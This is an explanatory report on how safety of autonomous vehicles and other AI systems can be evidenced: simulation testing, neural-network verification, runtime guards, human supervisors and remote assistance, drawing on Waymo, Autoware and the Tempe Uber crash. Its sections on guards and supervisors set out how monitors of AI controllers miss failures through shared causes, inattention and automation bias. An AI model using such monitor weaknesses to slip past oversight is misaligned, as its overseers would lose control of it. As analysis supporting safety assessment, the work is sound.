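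In a further experiment, the researchers told half the participants about this bias. Those participants rated their own driving at the 61st percentile instead of the 73rd, and demanded less of a human driver. Their demands on self-driving cars did not change detectably. Overall, participants wanted a self-driving car to be safer than 79% of drivers but a human driver to be safer than only 68%, so inflated self-image can't fully explain the higher demand on machines.

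People may also react more strongly when a product sold as a safety measure causes harm. Shariff and colleagues describe an experiment in which people preferred a vaccine with a 2% chance of not working to one with a 1% chance of not working but a 0.01% chance of directly causing harm. A company that advertises its cars mainly as lifesavers may provoke the same reaction when one kills somebody.

Not every study finds that people give extra weight to new harm. *Changes in Traffic Jams and Injuries Impact on Acceptability of Automated Vehicles* (Egner, 2024) tested whether people object to a rise in injuries more than they welcome an equal fall, and found no sign that they do.

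Many people also idealise human driving. In the DG Cities survey, 92% underestimated how many people are killed or seriously injured on British roads each year. The average guess was 11,402, but the true figure for 2023 was 29,711. In six workshops for the Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026), participants often assumed that a careful and competent driver would have avoided the crashes they discussed. A car that met the legal standard could therefore still disappoint them if it hit someone.

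In an early survey reported by Claims Journal (2018), people wanted self-driving vehicles to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones. Waymo's rate of injury crashes is less than a fifth of the human benchmark, which would already meet that standard, but its record is still too short to tell whether its rate of deaths would too.

These answers are about hypothetical cars, and people may behave differently when offered a real one. Most of the questions are also about riding in the car, though many of the people at risk are outside it. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement of AI Driving Capability* (2026) cites a survey in which pedestrians and cyclists viewed driverless cars more favourably than regular drivers did.

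A regulator shouldn't simply adopt the public's threshold, because that could keep a life-saving car off the road. But some of the public's demand is reasonable, since a person who really does drive well would be less safe in a car only 10% better than the average driver.

### When the average improves but some people are worse off

A fall in total deaths can hide a rise for one group. Suppose human drivers in a city are involved in 100 deaths a year, and a new driving system replaces them all. The system prevents most crashes between cars because it eliminates speeding and drunk driving, but it often misjudges cyclists who pass on the inside.

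| Road users | Deaths a year, human drivers | Deaths a year, new system | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car occupants | 60 | 15 | −75% |
| Pedestrians | 20 | 12 | −40% |
| Motorcyclists | 10 | 5 | −50% |
| Cyclists | 10 | 18 | +80% |
| Everyone | 100 | 50 | −50% |

The system saves 50 lives a year, but eight more cyclists die. Car occupants receive most of the benefit, while cyclists, who may never ride in the car, bear the new risk.

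The harm to cyclists would also be harder to detect than the overall benefit. Suppose the system drives a tenth of the city's miles for three years. Human drivers would be involved in about 30 deaths over that distance and the system in about 15. At the usual 5% significance threshold, the data would have a 92% chance of showing a fall in total deaths. Among cyclists, the expected deaths are 3 for human drivers and 5.4 for the system, and the chance of showing a rise is only about 30%. A regulator who waits for statistical significance will probably approve the system before learning about the harm to cyclists.

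Waymo's record shows no such transfer of harm, since its injury crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists have all fallen by more than 80%. To test Waymo's software before release, Kusano and colleagues group scenarios by type of conflict and type of road user, and require the software to do about as well as NIEON or better in each group. This can reveal a weakness with cyclists before anyone is hurt, if the scenarios include the situation that causes it. Britain's draft principles would forbid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". "Disproportionate" allows some increase, but the draft doesn't specify how much.

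Groups based on human crashes can still miss failures that human drivers would hardly ever have, such as dragging a pedestrian, as the Cruise car did. Waymo adds scenarios from its own test driving and its engineers' knowledge, but these help only with failures that somebody has seen or imagined. Unfamiliar failures are also harder for other people to avoid. A cyclist learns to watch for a driver who is about to open a door or turn without signalling, but has no such experience with a machine's mistakes.

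An average can also hide how harm is spread over time. One fleet might kill ten people every year in separate crashes, while another kills nobody for nine years and then 100 people in one afternoon of the tenth, when a faulty update reaches every car. Both fleets would meet the same limit on the average death rate, so a regulator who wants to prevent such a disaster also has to limit how many cars one fault can affect.

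## Can simulation and stress testing stand in for years of use?

It takes years of driving to measure how rarely a fleet of self-driving cars fails, and people bear the risk in the meantime. In simulation, engineers can run thousands of cars at once, choose what they encounter and let them crash without hurting anybody, so they can find faults much sooner than on the road. They can also estimate a failure rate, but the estimate is only as good as the simulator's reproduction of sensors, road users and how often each situation occurs.

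### Why plain simulation is slow

The simplest approach is a simulated road test, in which engineers send the car through ordinary traffic many times and count the crashes. If each run has probability *p* of a crash, *n* runs produce about *pn* crashes, and chance typically shifts that count by about √(*pn*). The typical error is therefore about 1/√(*pn*) of the count, so reducing it to 10% takes about 100 crashes. If the car crashes once in a million runs, that requires about 100 million runs.

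Testers can't work through every dangerous situation, because it takes an enormous number of variables to describe a traffic scene. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022) traces the difficulty to the combination of this and the rarity of dangerous events.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes dangerous situations more common in the simulator, then gives each crash less weight to compensate. Let *P*(*x*) be the probability of a situation *x* in real traffic and *q*(*x*) its probability in the altered simulator. Each run gets the weight

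*w*(*x*) = *P*(*x*) / *q*(*x*)

The estimated crash rate is the sum of the weights of the runs that ended in a crash, divided by the total number of runs.

Suppose another driver runs a red light in one run out of 10,000, and the car under test crashes in 1% of those encounters. The true crash rate is one in a million. Engineers then make the other driver run the light in half of all runs, and give each of those runs a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. In 20,000 runs, about 10,000 contain a red-light runner and about 100 end in a crash. The estimated crash rate is 100 × 0.0002 / 20,000, or one in a million, matching the true rate. Plain simulation would need 100 million runs, 5,000 times as many, to reach the same 10% error.

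The method works badly if the engineers make the wrong events more common. Suppose the car has a second, unrelated fault that causes a crash once in a million runs when everyone obeys the lights. The true rate is now two in a million. Only about 10,000 of the 20,000 runs could reveal this fault, so the test has a 1% chance of finding it. In 99 tests out of 100, the estimate will be about half the true rate. In the remaining test, a single crash with a weight of 2 will raise the estimate to about 101 in a million. Statisticians call the estimate "unbiased" because it is correct on average, but almost any single test will give the wrong answer.

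### Training traffic to cause crashes

Real traffic offers too many dangerous manoeuvres for engineers to choose them by hand. In a 2023 paper in *Nature*, Shuo Feng, Henry Liu and colleagues at the University of Michigan trained the cars around the one being tested to find these manoeuvres. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, and removed the long stretches of data in which everyone drives as expected, so the background cars learned only from dangerous moments. The researchers then tested real automated cars on tracks, surrounded by virtual traffic.

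Michigan Engineering's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* (2023) reports that the method cut the test miles required by 99.99%, a 10,000-fold reduction, although its headline gives a thousandfold one. *TeraSim* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2025) puts the speed-up at between 1,000 and 100,000 times. The saving depends on how rare a car's crashes are, so no single figure can apply to every car. If a car crashes every few hundred miles, plain simulation can measure its crash rate quickly.

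*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Michigan group now chooses which background car's behaviour to change. At each moment, for every manoeuvre that a nearby car might make, the software multiplies the manoeuvre's probability in real traffic by the probability that it would cause a crash. It then adds up the results for each car. The car with the highest total becomes the challenger, while the others drive normally. The weights from successive moments multiply, so if a crash requires two events that the simulator has each made 100 times more likely, it counts as one 10,000th of a crash.

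The testers treat the car as a black box, so they estimate the probability of a crash using a model of a human driver instead. The search therefore concentrates on situations that are dangerous for people, which could make a fault that no human driver shares hard to find. The method includes some ordinary behaviour to reduce this problem, but that may not eliminate it.

TeraSim, the group's open-source traffic simulator, provides the best-documented results. Sun and colleagues used it to test the planning software of Autoware, an open-source driving system, and estimated 4.16 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 2,000 times the human rate. *Part II* of Liu and colleagues' study (2026) reports 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. The ratio halved mainly because the human benchmark rose from 1.86 to 3.00 crashes per million miles, while Autoware's estimated rate fell by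 28%.

Either result is enough to keep this version of Autoware off public roads. Even if the simulator overstated Autoware's crash rate tenfold, the real rate would still be about 100 times that of human drivers. But the same tenfold error would make the test useless for a car that crashes about as often as people do.

### Finding failures, measuring their rate and checking repairs

Engineers use simulation for three purposes, and success at one is poor evidence of success at another.

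| Purpose | How engineers choose the situations | What the result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Finding failures | By how likely they are to cause trouble | How often the failures would happen in use |
| Estimating a failure rate | By their real frequency, or with weights that restore it | Errors in the assumed frequencies |
| Checking a repair | By repeating the failure and close variants of it | Whether the repair caused new failures elsewhere |

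Much of the research concerns the first purpose. *Navigating the Edge with the State-of-the-Art Insights into Corner Case Identification* (Shimanuki, Nascimento and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 110 studies of unusual, high-risk driving situations and found that 87 identified or generated such situations.

Adaptive stress testing, which Mark Koren and colleagues applied to driverless cars in 2018, searches for the most likely way to make a system fail. A learning program controls the surroundings, such as a pedestrian's steps and the errors in sensor readings. It receives a reward for causing a crash and a penalty for each unlikely event along the way. This steers the search toward crashes in which a pedestrian hesitates and away from ones in which a pedestrian leaps sideways at an impossible speed. Engineers get a plausible crash to study but no crash rate, because the search doesn't show whether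 the path it found is almost the only one or one of millions.

Liu and colleagues also gave Autoware a kind of driving test covering 14 skills, and it passed six. In simulated runs with a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk, it hit the pedestrian 79% of the time. The testers left out the easy cases and sampled the hardest avoidable ones most densely, so this figure isn't its overall crash rate with jaywalkers.

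Passing such a test is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the method assumes that a car that handles one case will probably handle similar ones. That assumption is risky for learned software. KataGo's evaluation of a Go position, for example, could change drastically when one or two stones changed colour. The researchers also tested, on a track, a Tesla running its supervised driving software, and it passed all ten cases. A car that failed a quarter of such cases would still have about a 6% chance of passing ten chosen at random.

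The simulated traffic revealed faults that nobody had planned to test for. In one small roundabout, Autoware got stuck when another car edged in at a particular position. At a junction, it stopped in the middle of a left turn to yield to a car facing a red light, because its prediction software ignored traffic lights. Neither fault necessarily causes a crash, so a crash rate can miss both. Sun and colleagues also describe a collision in which Autoware braked to a halt when a car cut in, then pulled away so slowly that the car behind hit it.

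Autoware's developers fixed the roundabout fault after the researchers reported it. A simulator is especially useful for checking such a repair because engineers can recreate the same traffic exactly, which they can't do on a road. As with KataGo's patches, they also need to test the repair under changed conditions, here with the other car in different positions, and repeat the wider search for faults.

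### Replaying fatal crashes in Chandler

Engineers can also study rare crashes by replaying those that have already happened. In *Waymo simulated driving behavior in reconstructed fatal crashes*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021) started with the 107 fatal crashes recorded from 2008 to 2017 in Chandler, Arizona, where Waymo runs its taxis. They kept 72 that involved a suitable passenger vehicle on roads Waymo had mapped with speed limits of 45 miles per hour or less. An outside engineering firm reconstructed the crashes from police reports, photographs and other records, without knowing that Waymo would use the results.

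The researchers then replaced one human driver at a time with Waymo's software. They timed the Waymo vehicle's approach so that the two vehicles would collide if neither reacted, and started it too far away for its sensors to detect the other vehicle. The other driver never tried to avoid the crash, which generally made the test harder.

| Driver whom the software replaced | Simulations | Crash avoided | Crash less severe | Outcome unchanged |
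|---|---|---|---|---|
| The one whose unexpected action began the conflict | 52 | 52 | 0 | 0 |
| The one who had to respond | 39 | 32 | 4 | 3 |

In all three unchanged cases, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. The software avoided the crash in all 20 simulations involving a pedestrian or cyclist, according to Waymo's *Replaying real life* (2021).

The perfect score in the first row is less impressive than it looks because it covers only crashes that human drivers started, through mistakes such as running red lights, drifting out of their lane or turning across oncoming traffic. Software that stops at red lights and stays in its lane won't start those crashes, but it may start others that no human driver would. Records of human crashes don't include these, and Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge that their study can't measure them.

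The second row is more informative, because driverless cars will continue to encounter human mistakes. Waymo's software avoided 32 crashes, 20 of them without braking or swerving hard. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026), in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, compared the software with NIEON, the model of an attentive driver, in 16 conflicts that developed further. Waymo's software prevented 12 crashes and NIEON prevented ten. This difference could easily be due to chance, but NIEON didn't achieve a lower risk of serious injury than Waymo's software in any of the 16.

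This comparison covers only the emergency. *Collision avoidance effectiveness*, Waymo's summary of the work, explains that NIEON inherits the Waymo software's earlier driving. NIEON therefore benefits from any caution the software showed before the conflict began.

These percentages don't forecast how many deaths Waymo would prevent. The researchers simulated only one version of most crashes, although police records leave speeds and positions uncertain. They also left out most of the surrounding traffic, so a van that hid a pedestrian from the original driver might be missing. In some of the avoided crashes, a slightly later reaction could have changed the outcome. The team got the same outcomes when it repeated the simulations, but this doesn't check whether the reconstructions were accurate.

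The crashes also become weaker evidence once engineers use them to improve the software. Scanlon and colleagues warn that judging the system on this small set alone risks overfitting, in which engineers tune the car to these crashes without making it safer in others. Waymo therefore also tests its software on thousands of other scenarios.

### How to test a simulator

Engineers have to check a simulator against reality before they can trust its results. Even the X-62A, a heavily instrumented research aircraft, behaved differently in flight than in simulation. One check for a traffic simulator is whether its simulated human drivers crash as often as real ones. Liu and colleagues' simulated drivers had 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records, and the mix of crash types also resembled local data.

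However, the match is partly built in. Each simulated driver has a small chance of ignoring a nearby vehicle for a while, which causes crashes, and the researchers adjusted the probabilities of such errors until the crashes resembled the real statistics. A simulator can produce the right number of crashes with the wrong mix of causes. It might have too many brief lapses and too few drivers who speed through red lights, and a new car could respond well to one kind of error and badly to the other.

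Models of human driving that researchers fit only to ordinary traffic have a different problem. Many assume that a driver's deviations from expected acceleration follow the normal distribution, or bell curve. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior*, found that this underestimates the frequency of extreme manoeuvres by more than four orders of magnitude on average. They propose that the chance of a deviation larger than *s* standard deviations is

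(1 + *s*/*a*)^(1/*k*)

where *a* sets the scale and *k*, a negative number, sets how slowly the chance declines. With their values for acceleration on one stretch of German motorway, *a* = 2.21 and *k* = −0.223, a deviation of more than five standard deviations has a chance of about one in 200. The bell curve gives one in 1.7 million. The two curves can look similar in everyday traffic, where nearly all the data lie, and still predict very different crash rates.

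Sensor models introduce errors of their own. Liu and colleagues gave Autoware the exact positions of surrounding objects, so their crash rate leaves out crashes that would have happened because the car failed to detect something. Waymo's Chandler study simulated the sensors' range, field of view and delays, and checked the model against recordings, but the model reproduced only average performance. A sensor that usually detects pedestrians in time can still cause a death on the rare occasion it doesn't. Skipping perception also makes less sense for newer "end-to-end" systems, in which a learned model converts sensor data directly into driving. *TeraSim-World* (2025) extends TeraSim to generate dangerous situations for these systems.

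The estimate also depends on how often the engineers assume each situation occurs. In the red-light example, they assumed that other drivers run the light once in 10,000 encounters. If the true figure is once in 2,000, the real crash rate is five times the estimate. More runs would narrow the confidence interval but wouldn't correct this error.

Crash records can supply a mix of crashes for testing, but mostly from human-driven cars. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) describes CrashSim, a system that uses evidence from real crashes to make simulated ones more realistic. But driverless cars crash in different ways. Jang found that the driverless car was standing still in 65% of its sideswipes with a vehicle going the same way, compared with 6% for human-driven cars. In crashes between vehicles on straight crossing paths, the figures were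 20% and 0.4%. A test based on human crashes would contain few crashes like these.

A stronger check would be to simulate Waymo's software on the streets it has driven and compare the predicted number of injury crashes with the 183 that occurred. That count is large enough to reveal an error of about 15% or more. If the simulator passed, engineers would have a better reason to start with high confidence in a new release, so they would need fewer road miles to confirm it. The check would still provide little evidence of how well the simulator predicts deaths.

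### Situations nobody thought to simulate

Simulated traffic can combine familiar elements in ways that no engineer planned, as it did in Autoware's roundabout, but it can't add an element that the simulator lacks. For example, a simulator without loose traffic cones won't reveal that a cone on the bonnet immobilises a robotaxi, and one in which the traffic lights always work won't show what a fleet does in a power cut.

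A test can also miss failures because of when it ends a run. Liu and colleagues reset each run when the car crashed, which is reasonable for counting crashes. But Cruise's car did some of its worst harm after the first impact, when it dragged a pedestrian. A test that stops at the collision can't find that failure, however many miles it covers.

Road experience can at least indicate how often such surprises occur. A statistical method that I. J. Good developed from Alan Turing's wartime codebreaking estimates this from the number of types that have appeared exactly once. Suppose a company sorts 1,000 randomly selected road incidents into types and finds 20 types with a single incident each. It should then expect about 2% of future incidents to be of a type it hasn't yet seen, if conditions stay the same. Engineers can add each new type to the simulator, but the 2% estimate doesn't indicate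 how severe the next new type will be.

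## Can proof, a safety guard or a human supervisor make up for missing evidence?

Road tests and simulations only sample a system's behavior, so both can miss a rare failure. Engineers sometimes compensate by proving that the system never behaves in a particular way, by adding a simpler device that stops it if that behavior occurs, or by having a person watch it. Each method can save a lot of testing, but each also relies on an assumption that testing would have checked, such as that the sensors are accurate or that the supervisor is paying attention.

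### What a proof about a neural network covers

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. An early version looked up its advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, which raised concerns that it would need too much memory for certified aircraft hardware. Researchers replaced the table with 45 small neural networks that fit into three megabytes. Katz, Barrett and colleagues then developed a way to prove how those networks behave (*Reluplex*, 2017).

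Each network takes five numbers: the distance and angle to the other aircraft, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five pieces of advice, "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side, and the system gives the one with the lowest score. The network has 300 units in six layers between its inputs and the scores. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and passes on the total if it is positive, or zero otherwise.

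Engineers had tested an earlier version in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a bad input could lie between two tested ones. Reluplex covers every input in a chosen range by searching for a counterexample. To prove that a network never reports "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead, it treats the network as a set of equations, adds the conditions that an aircraft is straight ahead and that "clear of conflict" has the best score, and looks for a solution. If there is none, the network never makes this error within that range.

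The search is hard because each unit can be on or off, which gives 2³⁰⁰ combinations. Reluplex starts from a trial solution that breaks some of the units' rules and repairs the violations one by one. It considers a unit's on and off cases separately only when repeated repairs fail, so it can ignore most of the combinations.

How useful a proof is depends on the property someone chose to prove. In about 11 hours of computing, Reluplex proved that none of the 42 networks checked would report "clear of conflict" in two sets of encounters with an aircraft straight ahead. Reluplex ran out of time on some other properties, and it found an input on which one network disagreed with the original table, so that network needed retraining. Another property was false for 35 networks, but the researchers decided that the behaviour was acceptable and that their property had been too strict.

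These proofs also take the five numbers as given. If a sensor reports an aircraft at five miles when it is at two, the network may give advice suited to five miles, and the proof is still valid. The proofs don't show that aircraft following the advice will avoid each other, which Katz and colleagues left for later work. Because their program rounded its numbers, they did not claim complete mathematical certainty.

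### How far verification has come

An annual contest, VNN-COMP, measures progress in verifying neural networks. The 2025 contest had eight teams and 25 sets of problems (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 contest had 13 tools and 30 sets (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*), and the winning tool settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. Each ACAS Xu problem now has a time limit of 116 seconds, although some originally took days.

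The contest includes some large networks, but the properties shrink as the networks grow:

| Network | Parameters | What the tools try to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Controllers for simple machines | 1,000–4,000 | In a mathematical model of the machine, it stays safe from every safe starting state |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | The advice is right across a whole range of encounters |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | The label of one image stays the same if each pixel changes by up to 1/255 of its range |
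| Indoor object classifiers | 466,000–7.4 million | The label of one object stays the same if the camera moves a hundredth of a millimetre or turns very slightly |
| VGGNet-16, an image classifier | 138 million | The label of one image stays the same if chosen pixels change within a set limit |

The vision transformers have only two or three layers, and they label about 60% of unaltered images correctly. Even on six networks that researchers had trained to be easier to verify, the leading tool failed to finish 2,994 of 60,000 tasks within 1,000 seconds each.

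The tools themselves can be wrong. One newcomer gave 955 incorrect or unsupported answers, partly because of a last-minute bug, and the fourth-place tool gave 94. The winner gave one, and the runner-up, which its makers built in two months with Anthropic's Claude Code, gave none. The organisers eventually want every tool to produce a proof that a separate program can check.

Engineers can describe "an aircraft straight ahead" as a range for each of five numbers, but nobody can write down the set of all images that contain a pedestrian. This is the main obstacle to proofs about driverless cars, and faster tools won't remove it. Engineers instead start from one image with a known label and prove that small changes to the image don't alter the label the network gives it. Such a proof rules out some sudden errors, but it doesn't show that the network will recognise a pedestrian in a new image.

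### Adding a guard

If engineers can't prove that a system always behaves safely, they may still be able to catch its failures in time. A runtime guard is a simpler component that monitors a complex system as it runs and overrides or stops it if it crosses a limit. In the standard arrangement, the Simplex design, a complex controller normally runs the system while a monitor checks it against a safety limit. When the controller is about to cross the limit, the monitor switches control to a simple backup that engineers can analyse fully. Trading firms use the same idea when they cap orders and losses.

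Suppose a neural network flies a drone that must stay inside a fixed block of airspace. A monitor tracks the drone's position using ordinary navigation equipment, and an ordinary autopilot turns the drone back before it leaves. The monitor has to trigger the autopilot while there is still time to turn. If the drone flies at 20 metres per second and the autopilot needs four seconds to turn it round, the monitor has to step in at least 80 metres before the boundary, so the drone loses the use of that strip.

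If the guard's misses are unrelated to the controller's failures, multiplying the two failure rates gives the failure rate of the pair. For example, if the controller fails dangerously once in 10,000 hours and the guard has a 1% miss rate, the pair fails once in a million hours.

Now suppose that a tenth of the controller's failures have a cause that also defeats the guard, such as glare that blinds a camera they both use. In a million hours the controller fails 100 times. The guard misses all ten failures with a shared cause and 1% of the other 90, so about 11 get through. In general, if the controller's failure rate is *p*, the share of failures with a common cause is *c*, and the guard misses a fraction *m* of the rest, the combined rate is

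*p* × (*c* + (1 − *c*) × *m*)

| Share of failures with a common cause | Uncaught failures per million hours, guard misses 1% of the rest | Guard misses 0.1% of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| 1% | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| 10% | 10.9 | 10.1 |
| 50% | 50.5 | 50.1 |

If the AI system and its guard share a tenth of their failures, making the guard ten times better at handling the rest hardly changes the overall failure rate. Engineers would lower it more by giving the guard its own camera, so that the two share fewer failures.

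Measuring the guard on real failures doesn't save time either. By the zero-failure rule, the guard must catch about 300 failures without missing one to show that it misses fewer than 1%. If the controller fails once per 10,000 hours, collecting that many failures takes 3 million hours, as long as it would take to test the controller and guard together for a rate of one failure per million hours. Testers can create 300 faults artificially in far less time, but only faults that somebody has thought of.

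### The case for trusting the guard

*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) argues that engineers should trust the AI as little as possible and rely on the guard. A neural network learns its behaviour from examples, and engineers have no strong method for showing that it will handle new cases equally well. A guard program that compares a position with a boundary is short enough for engineers to understand completely, and they may become confident that it has no faults.

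This also offers a way around the common-cause problem, because a guard with no faults can't have the same faults as the controller. Suppose engineers are 95% sure that the guard is faultless and assume the worst case otherwise, in which a faulty guard fails every time the controller does. Leaving hardware breakdowns aside, the combined failure rate is 5% of the controller's 1 in 10,000 hours, or 5 in a million hours. That is less than half the 11 in a million above, and it doesn't depend on the two parts failing independently. But the 95% has to come from analysis of both the guard and the limit it enforces, because a faultless program that enforces the wrong limit is no help.

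The argument works better for the drone than for a car, because the drone's guard needs only a position. A car's guard needs the locations of pedestrians, and finding them usually takes the same kind of learned vision system that the guard is meant to protect against. Bloomfield and Rushby accept this objection, noting that some proposed guards check each planned manoeuvre against physics or traffic law but use the main system's picture of the surroundings. If that picture is missing a pedestrian, the guard will approve a path that hits them.

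A guard can use simpler sensing instead of learned vision, as some automatic emergency brakes do, but it then covers fewer dangers. In tests by the American Automobile Association, current emergency brakes helped somewhat against rear-end collisions and not at all against side-on collisions at intersections. A guard with simpler sensing also brakes hard for harmless objects. A second vision system with different sensors and training would probably catch some of the first one's mistakes, but nobody can say how many, because some scenes are hard for any system to interpret.

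Bloomfield and Rushby suggest layering systems, as in a nuclear power station, where one system runs the plant, another keeps it within safe limits, and a third can shut it down. In a car, the main system might correctly identify a cardboard box and prepare to drive over it, while the emergency brake detects only an obstruction and stops the car abruptly. A cautious middle layer could change lanes early, so the brake rarely has to act. They also recommend changing the job where possible. For example, a shuttle on its own enclosed track doesn't need to recognise pedestrians, so a simple guard may be enough.

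For a car on an ordinary street, a guard is worth having, but its benefit is too uncertain to replace many test miles.

### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself with an operator behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

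| Seconds before impact | The car | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Travels at about 44 mph | Looks down towards where she had put her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the woman and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", discarding her previous positions at each change | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Identifies an emergency but holds back braking for one second | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
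| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gentle slowdown | Begins to steer at 0.02 seconds |

The software did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had added the one-second delay to prevent emergency braking after false alarms, and relied on the operator to act in a real emergency. The car did not alert her when the delay began.

The Volvo also came with its own emergency braking system, a guard with separate sensors that switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and the brakes could not choose between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's path. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed perfect sensors, so the real system might have done worse, but a separate track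 test also found that it avoided the crash or greatly reduced the car's speed. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and left Volvo's system on.

According to the NTSB, an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond and could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. The operator had spent 34% of her driving time looking down, and her phone was streaming a television show.

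### Why people miss rare failures

The formula for guards also applies to supervisors. Suppose a controller fails once in 10,000 hours, and its supervisor catches 99% of failures while watching but looks away 34% of the time. The supervisor then misses about 35 failures per million hours, which makes the system only about three times safer than the controller alone. Even this estimate assumes that the supervisor's lapses are unrelated to the controller's failures, but a dark road or heavy rain can make a hazard harder for both the car and the person to see.

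Reliable systems are also hard to supervise. A supervisor who works 2,000 hours a year would see this controller fail about once in five years. The NTSB reviewed research on air traffic control, simulated industrial plants and aviation crashes, and concluded that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures. They are worse at it when failures are rare, a problem known as automation complacency.

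Better automation can make supervisors worse at catching failures, which cancels part of its benefit. Suppose supervisors catch 90% of failures at first and miss 10 per million hours. Engineers then make the controller ten times more reliable, and the supervisors, who now rarely see a failure, catch only half. The rate of missed failures falls to 5 per million hours, but it would have fallen to 1 if the supervisors still caught 90%.

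The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the Tempe crash and listed Uber's poor oversight as a contributing factor. Green objects in *Death By Uber 4* that a loss of vigilance was inevitable after 72 uneventful trips around the test route. Green is right that a company should plan for operators to lose vigilance, though boredom doesn't fully explain why this one was streaming television. Uber had removed the second operator from its cars about five months before the crash, and supervisors rarely reviewed the in-car footage of the remaining one. Whoever was to blame, a safety estimate that assumed a fully attentive operator would have been wrong.

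An attentive supervisor can still miss a system's errors by trusting it too much. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's output even when other evidence contradicts it. In a 1999 flight-simulation experiment by the psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues, people with a reliable but imperfect computer aid sometimes followed its wrong advice even though accurate instruments showed it was wrong. Researchers have also cited this bias in the Patriot missile shootdowns of friendly aircraft in 2003.

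A human supervisor also needs time to take over. About 19 minutes before the Tempe crash, Uber's system warned that it was disengaging, and the operator took control three seconds later. At 44 mph a car covers about 60 metres in three seconds, but the alert before the crash came four metres before impact.

### Remote help for robotaxis

Driverless taxis have no operator on board. People in remote centres help when a car gets stuck or its software can't determine how to proceed, but this is quite different from supervising the car. Waymo's staff give advice, while the car's software does the driving and can reject their suggestions. In Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), the company said its staff had never driven cars remotely on US roads. Some can prompt a stopped car to move forward at 2 mph, but had done so only in training. Tesla's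 staff can drive its cars remotely at up to 10 mph.

Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for 3,000 cars in February 2026, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), so they couldn't watch every car. The fleet gave more than 400,000 rides a week, which left less than two minutes of an assistant's time per ride. There is also a common-cause risk, because if a power cut made a tenth of the fleet request help at once, there would be more than four cars for every assistant.

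How often the cars request remote help is not public. Seven American companies refused to disclose it to Edward Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported that he wants federal safety officials to investigate. Waymo's crash record measures the cars and their helpers together, so without this figure outsiders can't tell whether the record would be as good if the company had half as many helpers per car.

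Remote staff are also badly placed to prevent a crash. Waymo told Markey that signals take an average of 250 milliseconds to travel between a car and its overseas staff, and a car at 25 mph moves nearly three metres in that time, before anyone has reacted. Their help can also introduce errors. Markey's office cites an NTSB finding that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant, although the companies say their cars would ignore dangerous advice.

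### When a supervisor adds safety

Supervision works best when the machine can wait. A remote assistant can take a minute to study the scene when a robotaxi has stopped safely in front of confusing traffic cones, and a radiologist can take a second look at a scan. If the machine can't wait, the supervisor has to be watching already, as the operator in Tempe should have been.

The supervisor also needs information that doesn't come from the system being checked. The Tempe operator could have looked through the windscreen and seen the person whom the software never recognised as a pedestrian. A remote assistant who sees only the car's camera images can correct a wrong label but can't see what a blocked lens hides.

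Finally, the supervisor must be able and willing to stop the system. Uber's operator could brake at any time. A remote adviser has less power if the software can reject their suggestions. This limits the harm from bad advice but also makes the adviser a weaker safeguard.

After the crash, Uber put two people in each car again, limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift, and installed cameras that send an alert to the car and a report to a supervisor when the person in the driver's seat looks away for several seconds. The NTSB thought these measures only began to address the problem. The measures make it more likely that someone is watching, but a company that wants to rely on its supervisors still has to measure how many failures they catch. Airports do this for baggage screeners by inserting fake images of weapons into the X-ray display. Companies could test remote assistants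 in a similar way with recorded scenes.

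## What evidence can show that a trading system is safe?

A trading program can send thousands of orders before a supervisor has read the first one, so its owner needs evidence of its safety before it starts trading. Firms mostly collect evidence about profit, but a profitable program can still ruin its owner in a morning or disrupt the market for everyone else.

A trading strategy might earn a steady 12% a year but have a 5% chance each year of losing everything. It would have a 77% chance of getting through a five-year trial without that loss, and its record would then look excellent. Its chance of lasting 20 years would be only 36%.

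### Where machines clearly beat traders

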